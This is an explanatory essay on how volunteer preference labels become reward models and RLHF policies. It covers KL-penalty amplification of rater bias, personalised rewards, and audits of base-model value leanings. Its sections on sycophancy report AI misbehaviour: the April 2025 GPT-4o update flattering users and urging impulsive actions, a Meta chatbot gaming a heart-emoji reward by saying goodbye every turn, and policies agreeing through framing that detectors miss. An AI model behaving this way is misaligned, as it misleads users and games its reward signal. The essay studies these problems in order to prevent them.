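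Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence, however good their judgement. They want rater quality to count, partly to make manipulation harder. Weighting raters by quality is sensible for fact-checking, but on value-laden comparisons someone would again have to decide whose taste counts as good judgement.

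### Separate rewards for groups and people

A project can also avoid merging everyone's preferences. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that averaging over real differences in preference produces inaccurate rewards and serves individual subgroups badly. The simplest alternative is to train one reward model per group, which has the same limits as NUTMEG's separate answers for each group.

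*LoRe* (2025) learns a few shared reward functions and describes each person as a mixture of them. Person n's reward for an answer is

r_n = w_n1 v_1 + w_n2 v_2 + … + w_nK v_K,

where the v's are the shared functions and the w's are that person's weights. Suppose there are two functions, which score answer A at 2 and 0 and answer B at 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 1.6 and B 0.2, and would choose A about 80% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gives A 0.2 and B 0.9, and would choose it about 33% of the time. Training finds the functions and everyone's weights together. To add a new person, a developer fits only the K weights.

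Describing each person as a mixture of shared functions suits volunteers who contribute few comparisons. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a related method that needed only ten comparisons to fit a new person, and the casual volunteers in the invented project average 26. In its own tests, *LoRe* predicted new users' preferences better than the methods it was compared with. But the shared functions come from the people in the original data. If a group was missing from that data, there may be no mixture that describes its preferences, and ten comparisons from a new member wouldn't reveal the problem.

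Personal rewards work best when each user gets a separate answer. If everyone gets the same policy, the developer still has to combine the rewards. Averaging them for the two people above gives A a lead of 0.35, because the first person's scores differ by 1.4 and the second's by 0.7. The larger gap could mean that the first person cares more, or only that their choices were more consistent. Averaging would therefore give less weight to someone whose preference is strong but whose choices waver.

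Freedman replaces the average with a vote. For each prompt, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule determines the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes, because adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result. A developer can change the jury's members without retraining the language model, and anyone can inspect how each juror voted. In Freedman's tests, changing either the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. The jurors were simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so the tests show how the system works but not whether real people would accept its choices.

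*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for policies that can't improve on one goal without doing worse on another. In the 60:40 example, this rules out C, because everyone prefers B to it. Both A and B remain, so someone still has to decide whether the 60% should get their favourite or the 40% should avoid their last choice.

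Before choosing a rule for combining labels, a project can apply two or three rules to the same labels and list the comparisons where they produce different winners. If pooled Bradley-Terry and majority voting agree on 95% of all comparisons, the choice between them affects only the other 5%. People can read the answers in those comparisons, see which groups of raters each rule would overrule, and record why they chose one rule over the other.

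## Limiting how far training enlarges the remaining bias

Even after filtering and weighting, any reward model keeps some bias, such as a preference for long answers that nearly all the raters share. How much this bias grows during policy training depends largely on a setting that limits how far the policy may change.

### From a 60:40 vote to 98% of answers

Training for reward alone can push a policy into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model and maximise

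average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. Here β is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the β that described a rater's reliability. The best possible policy under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, π(y) is the trained policy's, and the sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

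Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and 60% of raters prefer A, so A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's. If the KL penalty weight β is 1, training multiplies A's odds by exp(0.41), or about 1.5, and the policy writes A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies A's odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the policy writes A about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1 and shows that direct preference optimisation has the same optimum.

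| Raters who prefer A | Policy writes A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 53% | 53% | 77% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The 53% row matches the hypothetical effect that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe for strained raters. A 3-point shift in the labels would become a 27-point shift in behaviour at β = 0.1.

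A modest lean grows this much because the objective rewards a high average score rather than agreement with the vote split. The policy gains 0.41 points each time it writes A instead of B. Moving from 50% A to 98% A adds about 0.20 to the average reward and raises the KL divergence to 0.61. At β = 1, the KL penalty for that move is three times the reward gain. At β = 0.1, the penalty is less than a third of the gain, so the policy makes the move.

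These figures assume that the scores keep their Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β value from one project means little in another that rescales its rewards. The figures also assume that training reaches the optimum, which real training only approximates.

This sharpening is useful on factual comparisons. If 60% of volunteers pick the right date, the policy should give that date every time. Slocum and colleagues also note that favouring the majority helps when disagreement is random error. But the same β also applies when raters prefer a warm comment on a poem or a needlessly long answer.

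### Which behaviour grows

Real policies choose among countless answers, so it helps to know which kinds will become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. Then

change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

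where the covariance and the average E cover the starting model's answers to that prompt. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength; the formula here keeps this section's meaning.) Agreement grows when agreeing answers tend to have high values of exp(r/β). If the starting model always corrects the user, A never varies, the covariance is zero and training has nothing to amplify.

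With a strong penalty, only average scores matter, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. With a weak penalty, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh the average. Suppose the starting model agrees half of the time. Every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in twenty scores 4 and the others score 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, 1 against 0.2, and at a penalty strength of β = 2 they rise to 56% of answers. At β = 0.5 they fall to 5%, because training now favours the few high-scoring corrections. If flattery were rare but scored very high, weakening the penalty would instead increase agreement, so a test at one penalty strength may not predict behaviour at another.

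The gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from raters' choices between the two. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias as the average log-odds of choosing agreement on such pairs. If the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model and labels are unlimited, this average equals the gap. It can be negative even when agreement wins most votes. For example, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time on the rest, agreement wins 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so agreeing answers get a lower average reward. When the preferences don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, the bias and the gap can have opposite signs.

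Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but Arena, compar:IA and chatbots with feedback buttons all collect labels from the people who wrote the prompts. A volunteer project could test it by showing a sample of prompts and answers to other volunteers and comparing their choices with the original users'.

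Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's doubt or wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." They had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, then scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and this share was similar across three reward models of very different sizes.

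They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point.

The reward still favoured correction on most prompts. The 30–40% figure is uncertain because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging style, and they didn't control for length.

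### Keeping minority answers in the policy

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the policy. It shows that a bias can arise even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, because the starting model already favours some answers. If that model writes A only 2% of the time, a 60:40 preference for A raises the figure to just 3% at β = 1, but to 54% at β = 0.1. In the paper's tests on Llama-2-7B, the starting model often favoured one of two answers almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were more even.

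Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(y). The optimum becomes π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), so a 60:40 split among raters produces a 60:40 split in the model's answers, regardless of the starting model's probabilities. The plain version damaged the text.Lacking any limit on which answers received the bonus, it gave a small model, OPT-1.3B, a perplexity (roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. They therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

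Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, has since replaced this fixed target with an adjustable one. It splits the KL penalty into a bonus for variety, with strength α, and a penalty for text the starting model finds unlikely, with strength β. The optimum is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α equal to β gives standard training, while α = 1 and β = 0 gives plain preference matching. If β = 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to produce either response, training on a 60:40 vote for A makes it produce A 98% of the time at α = 0.1, 88% at α = 0.2 and 60% at α = 1.

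On Mistral 7B models, the method gave a better balance of variety and quality than the usual approach of making each word choice more random. On hard school maths problems with 128 attempts each, it did 10% better than standard direct preference optimisation, which remained best on easy and medium problems. Quality fell as α grew, and the best results came from settings between standard training and full matching of vote shares.

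*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, whereas Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, which opposes that goal. The first explanation seems better, since without the penalty a 51:49 vote would produce the majority's answer every time. The paper's remedy divides each outcome's reward by its probability, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. Preference scores would need converting first, because their zero point is arbitrary. Scores of 1 and 2 would give a 33:67 split, but adding ten points to each would give 48:52.

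Matching vote shares can also give fewer users the answer they prefer. If 60% of users want warm comments and the policy writes warm comments 60% of the time at random, a user gets the preferred kind only 52% of the time. A policy that always wrote warm comments would satisfy 60%. Matching keeps minority answers available to people who ask again and stops the model from expressing only one view, but it doesn't give each user the kind of answer they want. Group-specific or personal rewards can do that if the system has enough information about the user.

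### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

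The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click rates a single answer instead of comparing two, but like volunteer preference labels, the clicks come from unpaid people. OpenAI said that the changes in the update had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

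An invented example shows how a second reward can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the flattering answer 5% of the time without the thumbs reward. Adding the thumbs reward at a weight of 0.5 raises that to 38%, and a weight of 0.7 raises it to 62%.

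The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Those user trials measured approval partly by thumbs clicks, as the new reward did, so they could miss the same problems. OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive.

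Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when metrics are good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users volunteer for early trials. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

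OpenAI didn't isolate the cause in its account, which it called an "early assessment". The update also included memory changes and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The thumbs data probably contributed, but the size of their effect is unknown because OpenAI published neither the weight on the thumbs reward nor a comparison with a model trained without it.

### Limiting the weight of user feedback

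A controlled experiment at Meta gives better evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot answers would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to only about 0.1% of messages. They trained three policies that differed only in the weight on this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3), with weights fixed at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tested all three on live users.

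| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training enlarged that association. The policy with the highest weight on the heart reward sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user was not leaving, and both heart-trained policies asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues saw no visible gaming of the reward at a weight of 0.1, but "bye" had already become nearly three times as common. All of these runs used a KL penalty, which didn't prevent the change.

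Another Meta team chose not to train directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that users tend to give a thumbs-up to final answers and friendly goodbyes, but not to useful clarifying questions. The team used a thumbs-up model only to help choose training examples, while trained annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. A volunteer project could use feedback clicks in the same way.

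If a project uses clicks as a reward, it should compare several small weights for that reward with a weight of zero. Each weight needs its own training run, which took Han and colleagues one to two days on 256 high-end chips. They suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but haven't tested this.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Main cost | Sign of failure |
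|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty | Less improvement, and the starting model's biases remain | The policy barely changes, or minority answers still disappear |
| Early stopping | Useful changes stop too | Reward rises while an independent measure falls |
| Soft labels | Several raters per comparison | Predicted vote shares don't match new votes |
| Correction to the reward | A reliable detector of the unwanted behaviour | The detector finds less of it, but people don't |
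| Limit on user feedback | Smaller gains in user approval | Phrases that attract clicks spread |

How much a stronger penalty reduces performance depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six penalty strengths on a small language model, using problems with checkable answers. At β = 0.3 on a task called PantryPlan, the policy kept its variety and solved 83% of problems within eight tries. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut the share solved within eight tries to 21%, compared with 82% for a rival method that rehearsed stored solutions. Preference training has no answer key, so the effect there may differ.

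*ARMOR* (2026) explains why ordinary penalties can fail to preserve variety. The KL penalty penalizes a policy for writing things the starting model would rarely write, but hardly penalizes it for abandoning things the starting model often wrote. Completely dropping one of two equally likely answers adds only ln 2, or 0.69, to the divergence. At β = 0.1, this subtracts 0.07 points from the reward. At β = 1, *ARMOR* found that the penalty acted uniformly on every change, good or bad.

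Early stopping limits how close the policy gets to the optimum, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it can't remove the bias from the target. Nie and colleagues derived a stopping rule from fifteen versions of a chatbot they trained to be engaging. According to the reward model, the twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In live use, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now keeps the win rate below 65% and aims for 60%, and engagement improved again in the next three versions. The threshold rests mainly on that one failure, so another project should set its own. Engagement is also a poor independent measure for a project concerned with flattery, since flattery may increase it.

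Soft labels act earlier, when the project fits the reward model, by using the vote shares as the training target instead of only the winner. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) defends this practice for any task on which annotators systematically disagree. If 60% of people prefer A-like answers and five raters label each of many similar comparisons, A wins the majority about 68% of the time. Training on those majorities raises the score gap from 0.41 to 0.77 before policy training begins.

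Keeping every individual vote works as well as soft labels when there are many raters. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that image classifiers trained either way had a calibration error of 0.019, against 0.082 for majority labels. With few annotators per image, individual votes worked better than soft labels. Nie and colleagues found little benefit in discarding disputed comparisons. Reward models trained only on unanimous labels and those trained on all labels, including conflicting ones, both judged about 71% of unanimous test pairs correctly. Volunteer projects should therefore keep individual votes, but this improves only the reward model. Policy training at β = 0.1 still turns an accurate reward gap of 0.41 into a 98% preference for the higher-scoring response.

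A correction to the reward can target one known bias. Shapira and colleagues subtract an amount λ from answers that agree with a user's false belief:

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 above every correction, λ is 0.41. This returns agreement to the starting model's rate while changing the trained policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. It doesn't remove sycophancy that was there before training. A separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ that holds the average rate steady.

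They haven't trained a policy with this correction, although they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among finished answers. The method also requires knowing which beliefs are false, because otherwise it would penalize the policy for agreeing with users who are right. A policy could also learn to agree through selective framing that the detector misses.

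Correcting the reward may not be enough if the behaviour has another source. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and now clean the training prompts as well.

A project can measure amplification by drawing 100 answers to the same prompt from the model before training and 100 after, then having people sort them without knowing which model wrote them. If raters favored warm comments over blunt ones 60:40, but training raises the number of warm answers from 50 to 95, the project should try a stronger penalty or more weight on variety. The same increase in answers that give the right date for a treaty would show that the training has worked.

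## Checking which values the reward model has learned

When a reward model favours one kind of answer, the bias may come from the language model it was built from rather than from the volunteers. An audit has to identify the source, because recruiting new raters won't fix a bias that raters didn't cause.

### How much raters' backgrounds matter

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paid 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings). The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were offensive.

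Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, Black participants had 44% higher odds of giving a higher rating than White participants, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. These differences in odds correspond to smaller differences in percentages. For example, if 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would.

Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, and political views made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. People in the same group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, agreement within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 after correcting for chance.

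Ali and colleagues then tuned seven language models on each group's ratings separately, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They also varied the rating scale and how they combined ratings. An AI judge scored the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Change in the training data | Effect on the tuned models' scores |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
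| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White raters instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Five-point scale instead of two options | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
| Average rating instead of the majority's | Toxicity 0.071 lower |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity 0.203 lower |

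The choice between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote had more than twice the effect of the raters' gender. Part of that effect may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating leaves about three per answer, while a majority vote leaves one. Requiring unanimity discards most answers, because raters disagreed on about 85% of them. The two-option version also dropped neutral ratings. Averages and majority votes both leave one rating per answer, so the 0.071 difference between them is better evidence that recording disagreement helps.

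In all three group comparisons, the group that rated the original answers more harshly produced the better-scoring model. But the judge scored toxicity and emotional awareness by its own standard, and nobody asked the groups whether they preferred the model tuned on their own ratings. The experiment also used direct preference optimisation, so it had no separate reward model to inspect.

The effects did not spread from one quality to another. Models tuned on women's toxicity ratings, for example, were no more emotionally aware than those tuned on men's. Preferences in everyday conversations may carry even less information about raters' wider opinions. In a small test using neutral conversations from PRISM, models tuned on about 600 comparisons each from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico did not reliably lean towards their own country's answers to opinion surveys. The American and British versions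 differed slightly in style, such as how often they used colons and question marks, but a classifier could tell their writing apart only 53% of the time. The test used a very small model and little data, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. All four versions were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which may reflect the language model they all started from.

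### Leanings that come from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for value biases in ten leading reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used a dictionary from psychology research to identify words that express agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words that express communion, such as "love" and "friends".

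Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. In earlier work that Christian and colleagues cite, one developer trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma to variations of "Love".

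Christian and colleagues found the same contrast before any reward training, in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words. They then trained their own reward models from both language models, with identical labels and settings, to see whether enough preference data would remove the difference. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but levelled off about a third of the way through. Across runs of different sizes, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Changing the source of the labels made little difference.

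Even 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap between these models and one built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

The 100,000 figure comes from one pair of values and small models, so it isn't a general threshold. Single-word answers are also very different from normal chatbot use. Still, with only 50,000 comparisons, the invented project's reward model could easily keep some of its base model's leanings.

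### Training a comparison model

An audit therefore needs a comparison model trained from the same base on other people's labels. A second base model is also useful. Suppose a team trains four reward models and records, for each, the average predicted chance that a rater prefers a warm comment on a poem to a blunt one.

| | Volunteers' labels | Comparison raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model P | 68% | 60% |
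| Base model Q | 58% | 50% |

Changing the raters moves the prediction by 8 points, and changing the base moves it by 10. A team that looked only at the volunteers' model on base P would see 68% and might attribute the whole lead to the volunteers. With only one base, the team could measure the 8-point difference between raters but wouldn't learn how much the base contributes.

Both sets of raters should label the same comparisons under the same instructions, and each model should get the same number of labels. The team should compare predicted percentages, because reward scores from different models may have different scales. It also needs to measure how much results vary by chance, which it can do by splitting the volunteers randomly into two halves and training a model on each half's labels. If those two models differ by 6 points, an 8-point difference between the volunteers' model and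 the comparison raters' model is weak evidence that the groups differ.

A small project might pay a census-balanced panel to label 5,000 of its comparisons, then train one reward model on those labels and another on 5,000 volunteer labels. The base model will probably influence these two models more than it influences one trained on the full dataset, so the test may underestimate how much the two groups of raters differ.

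### Accuracy on held-out labels

The simplest check is whether the reward model predicts the choices of people whose labels it wasn't trained on. Before training, the team sets aside all the labels from a random fifth of the volunteers. After training, it counts how often the model gives the higher score to the answer these volunteers chose. If the team set aside only some of a heavy contributor's labels, the rest could teach the model that person's tastes.

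The results need breaking down by group and by how much people contributed. If the model predicts 80% of the enthusiasts' choices and 60% of everyone else's, its accuracy in the invented project is 70% when every label counts equally and 61% when every person does. The second figure better describes how well the model predicts a typical volunteer's choices.

A reward model may be less accurate for one group only because that group's members disagree more among themselves. Suppose men split 80 to 20 on every comparison, while women split 60 to 40 in favour of the same answers. A model that always picks the more popular answer is right 80% of the time for men and 60% for women, and no model that ignores who is choosing could do better. To check whether disagreement explains the gap, the team can train a separate model on the women's labels. If that model predicts held-out women's choices 68%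 of the time and the main model predicts them 60% of the time, the main model has failed to learn some preference that women share.

This is hard to measure for small groups. If all fifty enthusiasts are men, holding out a fifth of the women gives 40 women and about 1,050 labels to test on. Treating those labels as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points around an accuracy of 65%. If the model's accuracy varies between women with a standard deviation of about 15 points, the margin is more than 5 points.

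Held-out accuracy also misses biases that the training and test volunteers share. If nearly all of them prefer longer answers, learning that preference makes the model more accurate. Held-out accuracy doesn't measure how well the model predicts the preferences of people who never took part.

### Agreement with opinion surveys

Surveys can show how a reward model's leanings compare with the opinions of people outside the project. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turned survey questions into prompts and had seven open reward models score each answer option. The calculation converts the scores for one question into percentages,

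share for option c = exp(r_c) / Σ exp(r),

and compares them with how a group of people answered. For ordered options, the distance between the two is the total movement along the scale needed to turn one set of percentages into the other. The alignment score is 1 minus this distance divided by the largest possible distance, averaged over all the questions.

Elle used American surveys covering 60 demographic groups. The reward models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They agreed closely on the order of income groups (0.91) but hardly at all on that of US citizenship groups (0.05). On PRISM, the alignment score for all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models.

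These overall scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a group splits 50%, 30% and 20% across three ordered options. A reward model that scores the options 2, 1 and 0 gets an alignment score of 0.86. Doubling those rewards leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the alignment score to 0.72. A model that gives all three options the same reward gets 0.85, so a model can score high without distinguishing between the options. A team should first put its reward models on a common scale, for example by choosing the multiplier that best predicts held-out labels, and include a model with equal rewards as a baseline.

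The survey should cover the community the project wants to serve. If the volunteers' model matches older French people's answers less well than the comparison model, the difference probably comes from the volunteers' labels. If both models match those answers equally badly, the team should look at the base model before changing its recruitment.

Elle's results mostly date from the third quarter of 2024, and the main experiments used one question format. Three of the seven reward models came from the OpenAssistant project, but without comparison models trained on other labels, the results can't show whether the volunteers' labels caused those models' leanings. Survey opinions also differ from preferences about chatbot answers, since someone who strongly supports a policy may still want a chatbot to explain both sides.

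Elle also tested whether adding a demographic description to the prompt would make a reward model match that group better. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the description. A project that finds a poor match can't expect to fix it by adding a description such as "an older woman" to the prompt.

### Identical answers under different prompts

A reward model may also judge an answer differently depending on whom the prompt describes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). In all 1,737 pairs, the difference should not affect the advice, as with requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and Skywork, a widely used reward model, scored the same answers under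 both versions. The test excluded answers containing demographic words that would need changing to fit the other version.

| | Extra reward under the white prompt | Extra reward under the male prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written for the white or male version | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Answers written for the Black or female version | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Half the difference between them | 0.09 | 0.15 |

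On average, the same answer scored about 0.24 higher under the white or male prompt. A constant shift like this has no effect on the training method Demir and colleagues used, because that method compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

The smaller numbers in the last row do affect training. They measure how much higher, on average, an answer written for the given prompt scores than one written for the other version. The reward model therefore rewards the policy for giving the two people different answers. If these rewards were on a Bradley-Terry scale and the KL penalty weight were 0.1, an advantage of 0.09 would turn an even split between two answers into 71:29, and an advantage of 0.15 would turn it into 82:18.

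Demir and colleagues found that the difference grew in training. They started from a language model tuned on conversations that never mentioned people, then trained it to maximise the Skywork reward. Its answers became more helpful, but AI judges rated it lower on treating people alike in substance, assumed ability and tone, and on avoiding unprompted comments about race or gender. A modified reward that penalised differences between the answers to paired prompts slowed this change but did not prevent it.

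A volunteer project can run the same test by writing answers to both versions of a prompt and scoring every answer under both versions. If it scored only one set of answers, it couldn't separate the harmless shift from the harmful one. The project should then repeat the test on its comparison model, because the test can detect a bias but can't show where it came from.

Someone still has to decide when a demographic detail should change the answer. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs and judged that the detail mattered in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. In another 466, they accepted either using or ignoring the detail. They acknowledge that people could dispute these judgements. Their swaps changed only explicit words, so the results can't show how names, dialect or other hints about a person affect the reward model.

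### Readable features of the labels

Surveys and prompt swaps can reveal only the leanings that somebody thought to test for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to search preference data without choosing the traits in advance.

1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's.
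2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with about four features from a set of 32.
3. Have a language model describe each feature in words after reading five strong examples. Keep the description only if a second model can use it to predict the feature in other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, while holding length constant.

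An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), instead turns preference data into written principles, which AI annotators evaluate. People can then read the principles to look for biases.

The table gives some of Movva and colleagues' results. LMArena is Arena's former name, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early dataset of labels from paid workers.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
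|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

Arena's voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, which improved safety by 37% on a reward-model benchmark without reducing general performance. Relabelling overrules volunteers with a safety standard, so a project that does it should publish the standard. Voters have good reason to dislike refusals of harmless requests, so the project also needs to separate these from refusals of dangerous ones.

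The short descriptions of features can be misleading. Raters who voted against answers about sustainability may have objected to the environmental message, or just to eco-friendly suggestions they hadn't asked for, so someone has to read the examples before deciding what a feature means. Movva and colleagues also warn that a feature may accompany people's choices without causing them.

The features captured about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance, so much of what a reward model learns could still go unnoticed. The analysis left out questions with objectively correct answers because the numerical representations are unlikely to capture correctness. The analysis also can't detect preferences about traits that never varied between the answers. PRISM's answers, for example, differed mainly in style, tone and refusal, while those in Community Alignment differed more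 in topics and values.

These features describe the labels, but the reward model may have learned something else. A team can run the same analysis on the reward model's predictions and compare the results with those for the labels. If volunteers are indifferent to slang but the reward model favours it by 10 points, the base model is a likely source of that preference. The team should use predicted probabilities instead of counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner. Otherwise a 55% preference would count as 100%, and the reward model would appear to exaggerate every preference in the labels.

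### Separating motives from demographics

Differences between datasets give some indirect evidence that motives matter. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour jokes and informality, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM dislike them. Arena's voters dislike refusals, but HH-RLHF's raters prefer answers that deflect unethical requests. Someone who came to Arena for free access to a model may well be annoyed when it won't answer. But the prompts, answers, instructions and people also differed between these datasets, so motives are only one possible explanation. Ali and colleagues paid all their raters, so their study offers no evidence on the effect of motives.

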